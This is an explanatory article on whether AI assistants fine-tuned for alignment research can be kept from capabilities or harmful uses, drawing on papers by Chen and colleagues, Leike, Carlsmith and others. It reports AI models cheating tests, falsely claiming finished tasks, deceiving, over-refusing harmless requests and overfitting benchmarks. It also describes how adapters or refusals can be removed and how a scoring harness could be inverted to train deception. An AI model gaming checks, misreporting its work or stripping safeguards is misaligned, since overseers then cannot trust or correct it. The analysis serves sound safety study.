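# Can AI systems built for alignment research be kept from other uses once fine-tuned?

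## Alignment assistants, fine-tuning and what repurposing means

An alignment assistant is an AI system built, fine-tuned or set up to help with alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to find training methods that make small language models less prone to faults such as deception. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to repair safety failures with very little human help. Such work requires an assistant to write code, run training jobs and judge the results, skills that are just as useful in nearly any other AI project, including harmful ones. Repurposing means using such an assistant for something other than alignment research, with or without changing the model inside it.

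### Alignment research, capabilities research and the work they share

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, while alignment research aims to make them use their abilities in the way people want. One of the ten alignment tasks in Chen and colleagues' study is to make Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, less sycophantic by training it to stick to the truth when a user believes something else. An example of capabilities work is the retraining of OLMoE Instruct, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, its makers raised its average on a set of popular benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) from 35 to 48 by redoing the later stages of training while leaving most of the earlier work alone.

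Alignment research and capabilities research both involve running training experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents pick a method, write the code, train the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, check the score and try again. Someone trying to improve a model's mathematics follows the same steps but uses a different test.

Separating the two fields cleanly is harder than the examples suggest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed defining AI safety research by goals that are measurably separate from general advances in ability. They gave each of 26 chat models an ability score based on a dozen standard tests, then checked how closely results on various safety tests correlated with it. For MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%, so ranking models by "alignment" on that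 test came close to ranking them by ability. The models are old now, but the difficulty comes partly from defining alignment by human preferences, since people tend to prefer competent answers.

Writers on the subject often call such work dual-use, and *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* explains the different things they mean by it. Outside AI, the term describes a technology that can serve good and bad ends as it stands, such as nuclear technology, which is used in both power stations and bombs. Alignment researchers often use it for research that advances both alignment and capabilities, and sometimes for a discovery on which both good and bad later inventions depend. Repurposing concerns the first of these meanings, since it involves a finished tool that someone can use for another purpose.

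### Pretraining, weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections. The model's weights are numbers that record the strength of those connections, and they strongly influence what it produces for a given input. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

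Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects prompts together with the answers that the model ought to give, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is the average negative log-probability of the desired output:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

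Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the tokens of the desired answer, and *p*_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to each token given everything before it. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the tokens of a two-token answer, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.16.

Pretraining uses the same loss. Lambert lists a few practical differences, including that fine-tuning leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum and moves the weights in smaller steps (for the OLMo 2 models, the peak step size in fine-tuning was a thirtieth of that in pretraining). For an alignment assistant, it matters more that the loss has no term for anything beyond the chosen answers. Fine-tuning on alignment tasks therefore trains the model to do alignment work better. It may also make the model worse at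 other work, but only as a side effect.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need ready-made answers. The model writes several attempts at a task, a scorer rates them, and the training procedure makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. The scorer can be an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, or a second network trained on human choices between pairs of answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's *InstructGPT*, which went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It has the same architecture as its predecessor, GPT-3, and differs only in its fine-tuning.

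All this takes far less computing than pretraining. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which also announced a plan to train AI systems to do alignment research, put the fine-tuning of InstructGPT at under 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Developers now use more computing for the later stages. For the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1, Lambert gives 147,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, still only about 5%.

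Low-rank adapters further reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning. In *LoRA*, Hu and colleagues (2021) left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on. The adapted model replaces a table of weights *W*₀ with *W*₀ + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin tables that hold the only numbers changed in training. An adapter of rank *r* has *r*(*n*_in + *n*_out) numbers, while a full table with *n*_in inputs and *n*_out outputs has *n*_in × *n*_out. With 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), there are 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues could reduce the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

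An adapter is also easy to remove, because *W*₀ without *BA* is the original model. If a developer restricts an assistant with an adapter but releases the adapter and the original model separately, the restriction applies only to people who choose to keep the adapter on.

### Open-weight models, hosted models and the harness

Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and change it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers and users reach it over a network, so the provider can filter inputs and outputs and decide whether outsiders may fine-tune the model.

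Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish a model from the system that developers build around it, which includes filters, web access and extra software for planning and acting. An assistant's harness is the software that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a score to improve. Chen and colleagues' agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. They were alignment researchers largely because of their harness, which included a briefing that specified which fault to fix and which benchmarks would count.

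A safeguard, meaning any measure to stop people from using a model for a given purpose, can be trained into the model's weights or run on the provider's server. Someone who copies the weights to another machine also copies any trained tendency to refuse certain requests, but not a filter that runs on the server.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. They define alignment as a propensity, or tendency, to use those capabilities in line with human intentions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. It makes poor assignments even though it can make the best ones when gender and age are not factors.

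They also express the difference mathematically. For an ability θ and a task of difficulty *b*, a standard model of test results gives the chance of success as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and *a* sets how steep it is. More ability never lowers the chance of success in this model. For a tendency, they use a hill-shaped curve, with high success inside a band and failure on both sides. In one example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. These offers are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that is too cautious takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

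Refusal is a tendency in this sense, because a model that declines to write malware may still be able to write it. A test that records only the refusal does not show whether the model has that ability. "Confining" an assistant to alignment research can therefore mean that it lacks the skill for other work, or that it has the skill but does not use it when asked.

What fine-tuning produces depends partly on how it changes a model, which is disputed. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, in which pretraining determines most of a model's potential and later training draws it out. He thinks this view is likely to hold for light fine-tuning of the kind suited to specialising a model, but likely to fail for frontier models, whose makers now use large amounts of computing for reinforcement learning. If he is right, an assistant made by light fine-tuning probably keeps most of its base model's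 abilities.

### Two readings of the question

Whether an alignment assistant can be kept to its purpose once fine-tuned depends on who fine-tunes it. If the developer trains a general model on alignment work, hoping to produce a specialist, the question is whether that training reduces the model's other abilities or at least makes it less likely to use them.

Repurposing can also mean that another party fine-tunes the finished assistant further. The question is then whether the developer's limits survive. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for the amount of further training that a safeguard in the weights can withstand. This sense of repurposing matters only where outsiders can train the model, either because its weights are open or stolen or because the provider offers fine-tuning as a service.

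Answering one reading of the question does not answer the other. Fine-tuning might leave an assistant poor at everything except alignment work, but a few hours of further training might restore its other abilities. An assistant could also remain a generalist and have refusals that are very hard to train away.

### Four kinds of repurposing

Repurposing an alignment assistant for capabilities research requires the least change. Chen and colleagues score a training method by how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score it closes, (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline), so a model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. This formula works for any test. Their harness, which Anthropic has released for others to build on, already runs GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to check that a safety method has not damaged the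 model's general ability. Making GSM8K the target would start to turn the agent into a capabilities researcher without changing its weights. A new instruction and a new score should be enough, with fine-tuning needed only if the assistant has lost the skill or learned to refuse.

A second use is the reverse of the safety goal, such as training a model to deceive. Work on honesty needs a way to measure deception, and a training procedure can reward a high score on that measure as easily as a low one. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) treats deliberate misuse of alignment methods as a real risk, though it opposes halting alignment research because of it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) leaves open the empirical question of whether alignment work raises the risk of misuse, and asks that technical papers include a short assessment of that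 risk. Here too, an instruction is enough to repurpose the assistant, if the assistant accepts it. Training the assistant to refuse is difficult because the forbidden request can look like ordinary work. Chen and colleagues' tests for jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards) wrap harmful requests in role-play, rewritten wording and adversarial strings of text, and an assistant that builds defences against such attacks has to be able to handle them.

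Repurposing can also mean harmful work unrelated to AI research. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that an agent able to search the literature, write and run code and order laboratory reagents is inherently dual-use. It adds that tool access, code execution and web browsing invalidate safety guarantees that hold for a model in a chat window. Developers commonly train general models to refuse the most obvious requests of this kind, so simply asking will often fail. The user then needs a jailbreak or, with access to training, can try to fine-tune the refusals away.

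The developer's own staff can do any of these things. Unlike everyone else, they hold the weights, write the harness, and can go back to a version of the model from before the restriction. They usually need only a new instruction, and the most readily available other use is capabilities research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes and criticises a plan in which agents build the case that each new generation of agents is safe, and eventually take over primary responsibility for alignment research. An assistant in that job works inside the organisation that is building the more capable model. The people there decide what the assistant's weights will be, so no safeguard in those weights can bind them.

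## The argument that help with alignment is also help with AI development

An assistant good enough to help with alignment research may speed up AI development by as much, or by more. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who led the alignment team at OpenAI, argued for building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning a system aligned and able enough to help people align its more capable successors. He argued that alignment researchers had more ideas than people to pursue them, and that an assistant would let an organisation do more research by adding computing power. But he acknowledged that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress, because people doing empirical alignment research spend most of their time on the same tasks as other machine-learning researchers.

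Leike answered that developers would automate machine-learning research anyway. He thought the main obstacle was the models' ability, so by the time a model could contribute much to alignment, developers would already be automating the rest of the field. If so, building an alignment assistant would not change the overall rate of AI progress.

The case against building such assistants needs four premises:

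1. Alignment research and capabilities research call for largely the same skills.
2. Nobody can build an assistant that is skilled enough for alignment research but not for capabilities research.
3. People will use the assistant for capabilities research, and without it they would have had no equally good tool.
4. The earlier arrival of dangerous AI costs alignment more than the assistant contributes.

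An assistant that is easy to repurpose can still do more good than harm, so anyone making this argument has to consider other tools and lost time as well as skills.

### The skills that both kinds of research need

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people judge the results. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improves. Capabilities research includes a lot of this, and a typical score is how well a model predicts internet text. "Normal science" covers experiments and mathematics, where researchers check whether an explanation fits the data, what it predicts and whether a proof is right. In "conceptual research", people have no experiment or proof to judge the work by, so they can only think and argue, as they do in philosophy. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's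 sense because others could test its predictions.

Alignment research includes work to improve a measurable score, normal science, and conceptual research. Lowering a model's rate of sycophancy on a benchmark is an example of the first. Carlsmith's examples of normal science include testing whether weak supervision can draw out the abilities of a stronger model. His conceptual examples include attempts to define agency formally and overall plans for making advanced AI safe.

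*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has done a crisp task well, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. They may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. Fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research because its target is hard to measure. Researchers can soon tell from a benchmark whether a change has made a model more capable, but they can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the model they care about.

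The two fields do differ. *Cyborgism*, a post about using language models to speed up alignment research, describes capabilities research as largely trial and error with quick feedback, and alignment research as wordier, more philosophical and often out of contact with reality. But assistants do best in the part of alignment research that most resembles capabilities research. Carlsmith's explanation is that once developers can judge a kind of work, they can train a model on that judgement, or at least tell whether their changes are helping. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The Institute's researchers expect the early stage of automation to look much like this, with agents raising scores on alignment metrics, building test environments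 and monitoring models' outputs, while people choose the targets and decide what the evidence means.

In *24* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Leike drew a practical conclusion from this. He separated designing and running experiments from deciding what research to do, including small decisions such as what to try next after finishing a paper. He expected machine learning in general to get very good at the experiments, but thought his team would have to automate the decisions to speed up alignment in particular.

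Whether they can do that depends partly on whether people can recognise good work. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a longer defence of OpenAI's plan, Leike argues that judging research is easier than producing it. By his estimate, writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. He admits this does not show that alignment research is also easier to judge than to produce. It is also weak evidence about the fuzzy tasks, because a typical machine-learning paper includes experiments or proofs that reviewers can check.

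Abram Demski's experience, described in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), fits the pattern. He found language models useful for programming, where he could keep pointing out faults until the code worked. He got nothing of value from them on the mathematical philosophy that makes up his own alignment research, although both tasks involve turning ordinary language into a formal one. He ran no systematic test, and he noted that language models help beginners more than experts, so the difference might be because he is a better alignment researcher than programmer. Most of his experience was with versions of Claude older than Claude 3. A year later, Carlsmith thought frontier models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

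Even an assistant that was equally good at both kinds of research could be more useful for capabilities, because its mistakes matter less there. According to developers' figures cited by the Institute's researchers, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Carlsmith points out that if such behaviour spoils a capabilities project, the training run fails and the researchers try again. But a flaw in the evidence that a model is safe may come to light only after the developer has deployed the model.

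An assistant could speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, even while using the same skills for both, because it supplies thinking and alignment research may depend less on computing power. Carlsmith thinks that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments, though this would change if researchers had to compare different forms of pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny make a related point in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), a post about handing safety work over to AI systems. They expect that extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, will help more with making AI systems fit for this role than with capabilities research.

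### Whether an assistant could be narrower

A developer could try to avoid this problem by building an assistant that can do alignment research and little else. In OpenAI's plan of August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu claimed that alignment research needs only "narrower" systems, with human-level ability in the relevant fields. Many of the tasks can be done as writing or coding, and the system doesn't need unrestricted access to the internet. They expected such a system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one, but did not claim that its narrowness would prevent anyone from using it for other research. They also acknowledged that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

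Leike wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that the assistant would not need to know much about biology, physics or human society. But his team would probably fine-tune a general language model that does understand these subjects, and could then apply some "targeted brain damage" as a precaution. He thought the assistant could also do without long-term goals, a lasting memory and the ability to run arbitrary code.

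Taking out biology might prevent some harmful uses, but it would hardly hinder capabilities research. Leike's assistant has to match people in a few fields, including machine learning. A ban on running code would hinder both capabilities research and much alignment research. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, had to run code to test their training methods.

Alignment research also requires some breadth. Carlsmith accepts that it touches on human psychology, game theory and computer security, a wider and more dangerous range of subjects than most scientific specialities involve. An assistant never trained on these subjects would need very different pretraining from the usual kind. A critic of OpenAI's plan argued that solving alignment requires understanding human goals and values, engineering the most advanced models, and handling systems that may work against their makers. An assistant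 that could help with all of this would be close to a general AI. The same critic preferred to call it an "AI research assistant" because they thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find a way to make it useful for alignment but not for AI research in general.

This objection applies mainly to an assistant that would take over most of alignment research, as OpenAI intended. A model that does one job, such as checking another model's outputs for signs of deception, could be much narrower. But it would leave most of the research to people, and Leike wanted an assistant because there were too few people to do it.

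### Who would use it for something else, and what they would use otherwise

Charlie Steiner's *Take 2* (2022) calls building tools for alignment research a legitimate strategy, but a dual-use one. He had in mind better text completion, literature search and coding assistants, which nearly everyone doing intellectual work would want. Advancing these tools brings them forward for other people too, even if the developer keeps the weights private. He thought they were much more likely to favour engineering over philosophy across society than the reverse, which would make everything happen faster and be harder to react to. If he is right, restricting a single assistant has limited effect, because other developers can build their own with methods that its development helped to advance.

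Other teams at the same company might also use an alignment assistant. OpenAI's critic imagined the alignment team training an assistant that made real progress on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The critic asked whether it could also speed up development in the rest of the company, by how much, and whether the company would use it that way. Leike's reply about automation did not satisfy the critic, because Leike gave a reason why AI research would speed up anyway but did not say why that would be acceptable.

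Leike's reply holds only if automation is coming regardless and the alignment assistant doesn't bring it forward. Anthropic's report that its frontier models already help build their successors supports the first condition. An alignment harness built around a general-purpose model, like Chen and colleagues', gives capabilities researchers little they don't already have. The reply is less convincing when an alignment team invents a new way to make agents better at research, because that method might otherwise have arrived later.

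Carlsmith gives a similar reply to the worry about speeding up AI. Companies already devote so many resources to capabilities that people motivated by safety are likely to add comparatively little, and the benefits to safety can easily outweigh that addition. He also notes that these people can concentrate on using AI labour for safety once it is available, without trying to make it available sooner. An argument from early 2026 challenges the first of these points. Some people believe both that a modest effort could greatly improve the skills alignment needs, because the companies have neglected them, and that it couldn't speed up AI development, because the companies have already found the easy improvements. These beliefs are hard to reconcile if alignment and AI development need many of the same skills.

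The more accurate Leike's forecast is, the less a developer gains by keeping an alignment assistant away from capabilities research. A capabilities researcher who has the general model loses almost nothing when a developer restricts the version adapted for alignment. The restriction matters more when the assistant has skills the general model lacks or will do things the general model refuses to do.

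### Advancing only the skills that alignment needs most

Some researchers accept the overlap and want to improve the skills that alignment particularly needs. Demski proposed that developers treat improving those skills as a safety priority, so that even their public models would help safety research more than capabilities research. He suggested pairing safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them, fine-tuning a model on the researchers' detailed corrections, and connecting models to proof-checking software. The resulting assistant would be more useful to alignment theorists, but it would still be able to program and would be no less useful to anyone else.

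*Cyborgism* proposes giving up autonomous assistants. Instead, a person steers a base model with a tool called Loom, which writes many continuations of a text as a branching tree, and the person removes the branches that drift off course. The plan includes studying how alignment research differs from capabilities research, in the hope of finding methods that help only alignment. The post still predicts that most such tools will serve both purposes, and notes that capabilities researchers may gain a lot from clearer thinking. It also warns that people will be tempted to record how a person steers the model and automate the steering, which would bring back the autonomous agent. Its suggestions for keeping the tools among alignment researchers would probably work less well as the tools became more useful.

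Greenblatt and Stastny make a more ambitious case, for a situation in which people are short of time and hand nearly all safety work to AI systems. These systems would need to automate AI research and development, and also deal with messy conceptual questions, anticipate safety problems and make sound strategic decisions where feedback is poor. Greenblatt and Stastny want developers to advance these further skills relative to general ability, so that the handover can happen with systems only slightly more capable than it requires. They expect less capable systems to be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, meaning to work secretly against the people in charge. They accept that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. Their plan deliberately uses systems that can do capabilities research, and its benefit comes from automating safety work before even more dangerous abilities arrive.

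Opponents of selective acceleration replied in 2026 that weakness in the same skills holds back both alignment research and AI development. Models reason badly about messy concepts and become unreliable when there is no known answer to check against, which limits them in both kinds of work. Improving a narrow skill can also improve broad ones. Asking models to think step by step, which had seemed harmless, helped lead to today's reasoning models, and experiments have found that training on one skill can similarly improve others. The opponents also expect a lack of trustworthiness to be a greater obstacle than a lack of ability to handing alignment research over to AI. A model that is excellent at conceptual work is still a poor alignment researcher if it flatters or deceives its users, so working directly on those faults might help the handover just as much, with less risk of speeding up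 AI development.

They grant that skill at philosophy is probably more useful for alignment than for AI development, and they would be less sceptical if someone showed a language model improving at a narrow skill through a method that did not work elsewhere. But the conceptual skills involved don't seem to be confined to philosophy. Carlsmith counts forming hypotheses, choosing between experiments and "research taste" (a sense of which projects are worth pursuing) among the skills capabilities research needs. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that poor research taste could slow alignment research. Training that improves a model's judgement about alignment projects may well improve its judgement about capabilities projects too. The resulting assistant would then be better at both, though selective acceleration could still be worthwhile if alignment gained more.

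### Research that takes years however many people do it

Nate Soares's objection would hold even if an assistant helped alignment more than capabilities. He argues that research with this effect isn't necessarily good overall, because some alignment work takes a long time to finish. In his simplified model, alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 fall into four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many researchers are available. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years leaves only 24, and alignment fails even if the research that brought it forward also completed all 900 of the other person-years.

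Soares thinks that work close to observing how current models behave is relatively easy to divide among many people, while work that needs new concepts is harder to divide, because a field may have to wait for a new generation of researchers who have grown up with a flawed theory and can see past it. If this is correct, AI assistants speed up the work that was already easiest to speed up by hiring, because the tasks that suit them best, running experiments and improving benchmark scores, are also easy to divide.

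The following illustrative example uses made-up figures to show how much this matters. Suppose alignment needs 20 years of work, including 5 years of serial work that an assistant cannot speed up, and that dangerous AI is 10 years away. Suppose also that the serial work and the rest follow one another. If the assistant makes capabilities research *c* times faster and the remaining 15 years of alignment work *a* times faster, alignment finishes first only if

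$$5 + \frac{15}{a} < \frac{10}{c}$$

| Speed-up of capabilities research | Years until dangerous AI | Years left after the serial work | Speed-up needed for the other 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | More than 3 times |
| 1.25 times | 8 | 3 | More than 5 times |
| 1.5 times | 6.7 | 1.7 | More than 9 times |
| 1.75 times | 5.7 | 0.7 | More than 21 times |
| 2 times | 5 | 0 | No speed-up is enough |

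In this example, alignment would take 20 years without an assistant and dangerous AI would arrive in 10, so doing without one doesn't solve the problem. An assistant that sped up only alignment would have to do so more than threefold. If it also made capabilities research 1.5 times faster, it would need to speed up the 15 years of alignment work more than ninefold. A safeguard that prevented its use for capabilities research would bring the requirement back down to threefold. But Leike expected capabilities researchers to have another model that sped them up by just as much, in which case the safeguard would make no difference. The assistant could then only help, but it would still need to make the alignment work more than nine times faster for that work to finish in time.

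The results depend heavily on the assumption that the serial work has to happen separately from the rest. If both could happen at the same time, the requirement at 1.5 times would fall from 9 to 2.25. At 2 times, the serial work would still not finish until dangerous AI arrived.

The assumption that an assistant cannot speed up serial work is more debatable. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that AI systems as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At 30 times, the 5 serial years in the example would shrink to two months, and Soares's 25 years to ten months. If capabilities research ran at twice its normal speed, the other 15 years of alignment work would then need to go only a little more than three times faster. The assistant would have to do conceptual research well, and people would have to trust results that they find especially hard to judge.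 Greenblatt tentatively gives AI systems a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month, provided they start out well suited to the job. Soares considers even 25 years somewhat optimistic, given how many times a field may have to rebuild its basic ideas. Both figures are guesses, and much of the gap between them depends on whether AI systems can do that rebuilding at their own speed.

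## What the assistants built so far are made of

How easily someone can repurpose an alignment assistant depends on how much of it is specific to alignment. Chen and colleagues' August 2026 paper shows this most clearly because it describes each part of their system.

### One run from start to finish

Each run deals with one failure. First, four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web and compile a survey of known methods, with a recipe for each. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel until their scores stop rising, for at most 48 hours. Each one reads the survey, picks a method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results, so that it can't make up a rationale afterwards. If a monitor (also Claude Opus 4.8) approves the code, the agent trains a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scores it. The agent posts its score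 and code to a forum where the other four can build on them, then starts again with a file of notes on what it has tried.

Each failure has three to five public benchmarks. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of *c*_b, the share of the gap to a perfect score that they close on each benchmark *b*:

$$S = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\right)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, below the ordinary average of 50%. If it makes no progress on the third benchmark, it scores zero, so an agent can't score well by focusing on one benchmark and ignoring the others. The best methods that Chen and colleagues report closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

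| Failure | What the benchmarks penalise | Model trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicting its own belief under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
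| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
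| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Each trained model must also pass a check on general ability. It answers 300 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, 200 from GSM8K, and 200 from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. A method fails if the 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lies entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a model can lose about 11 points and still pass. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

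Chen and colleagues checked whether the methods had done more than fit the benchmarks by testing them on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The model trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on all ten failures. They also used Petri, a tool in which one model plays a user trying to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and then grades the result. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also carried over when they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

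### The comparison with researchers, and its limits

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and it took them an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

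In a second experiment, more relevant to repurposing, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need an expert to choose their direction. But agents in both groups had read the same published research, so the result doesn't show that they could manage without human work. If the same is true in other fields, someone repurposing the system wouldn't need an expert either, as long as the new field had good published research and a usable way to score results.

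Even where benchmarks exist, they only approximate how a model behaves in real use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also expect some failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment might then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If so, a loop of proposing, training and scoring suits capabilities research at least as well as alignment research.

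### Which parts are specific to alignment

Chen and colleagues do not discuss using their system for other goals. They call this kind of alignment work comparatively safe to automate, but they mean that an agent's mistake is less likely to go undetected when a benchmark judges the work than when a human does. Any claim about what each part would need for another purpose is therefore an inference from their description.

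**The model.** They describe no fine-tuning of Claude for alignment research, and a capabilities researcher could use the same model as it is. Claude is probably the greatest obstacle to someone with a harmful goal, because it may refuse to help train a more deceptive model, though the experiments did not test this. Anthropic also controls access to Claude, but the harness does not depend on a particular model, so someone could connect it to a less restricted one, probably with worse results.

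Four agents search the literature. One covers general methods of safety training, one the particular failure, one its causes and how to measure it, and one recent related work. A new goal would need new search topics. Removing the literature survey seemed to lower the agents' score on sycophancy by almost nine points, from 29.4% to 20.7%, but this compares only one run of each kind, and repeated runs differed by more than that. The system might work less well in a field with little published work.

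The training code would hardly have to change for another use, because the agents write it themselves. The harness accepts any program that trains the target model and returns its weights. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 28% on preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Developers use both for many purposes. In 63% of the methods, the agents added something to keep the model close to its original behaviour, which is useful whenever a developer wants to add a skill without losing others.

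In a test on sycophancy, most of the agents' improvement came from self-distillation, a technique not specific to sycophancy in which a model learns to match the word probabilities of another version of itself. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, with any data they liked, they closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing them to add self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and removing the limits on method raised it to 26.4%. Chen and colleagues ran each variant only once, on one failure, so the results give only a rough idea of how much the general technique contributes.

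The score is the share of the gap between a model's starting result and a target that training closes. For capabilities research, a user could keep this formula but would have to replace the benchmarks and the briefing that describes them. To make a model worse, the user could keep even the benchmarks and set the target at 0 instead of 1. A model that fell from 0.4 to 0.1 on an honesty test would then have closed (0.1 − 0.4)/(0 − 0.4), or 75%, of the gap. The agents have already made a model more deceptive by accident. One of their weakest methods for reducing deception improved the benchmark score slightly, but the model's deception score under Petri rose from 7.5 before training to 8.1 after it, on a scale where 10 is worst.

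Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark, and they left out those on which the model already scored near the top or the bottom. Choosing new benchmarks with the same care would perhaps take days for someone who knows the field. Many capabilities benchmarks already exist, but someone with an unusual harmful aim might have to write one.

The agents' output closely follows the score. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection tests, the same method closed 2% and −12%, so on one of them the model got worse. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, against ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. Their highest-scoring submission reached 48, but it failed the evaluation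 because the model had started refusing more harmless requests. The best submission to pass scored 21.6. Without the check on refusals, the same agents would have delivered a noticeably different model. The system's goal seems to come mostly from the scores and checks that people choose, and only slightly from the agents' own judgement about what a safe model is.

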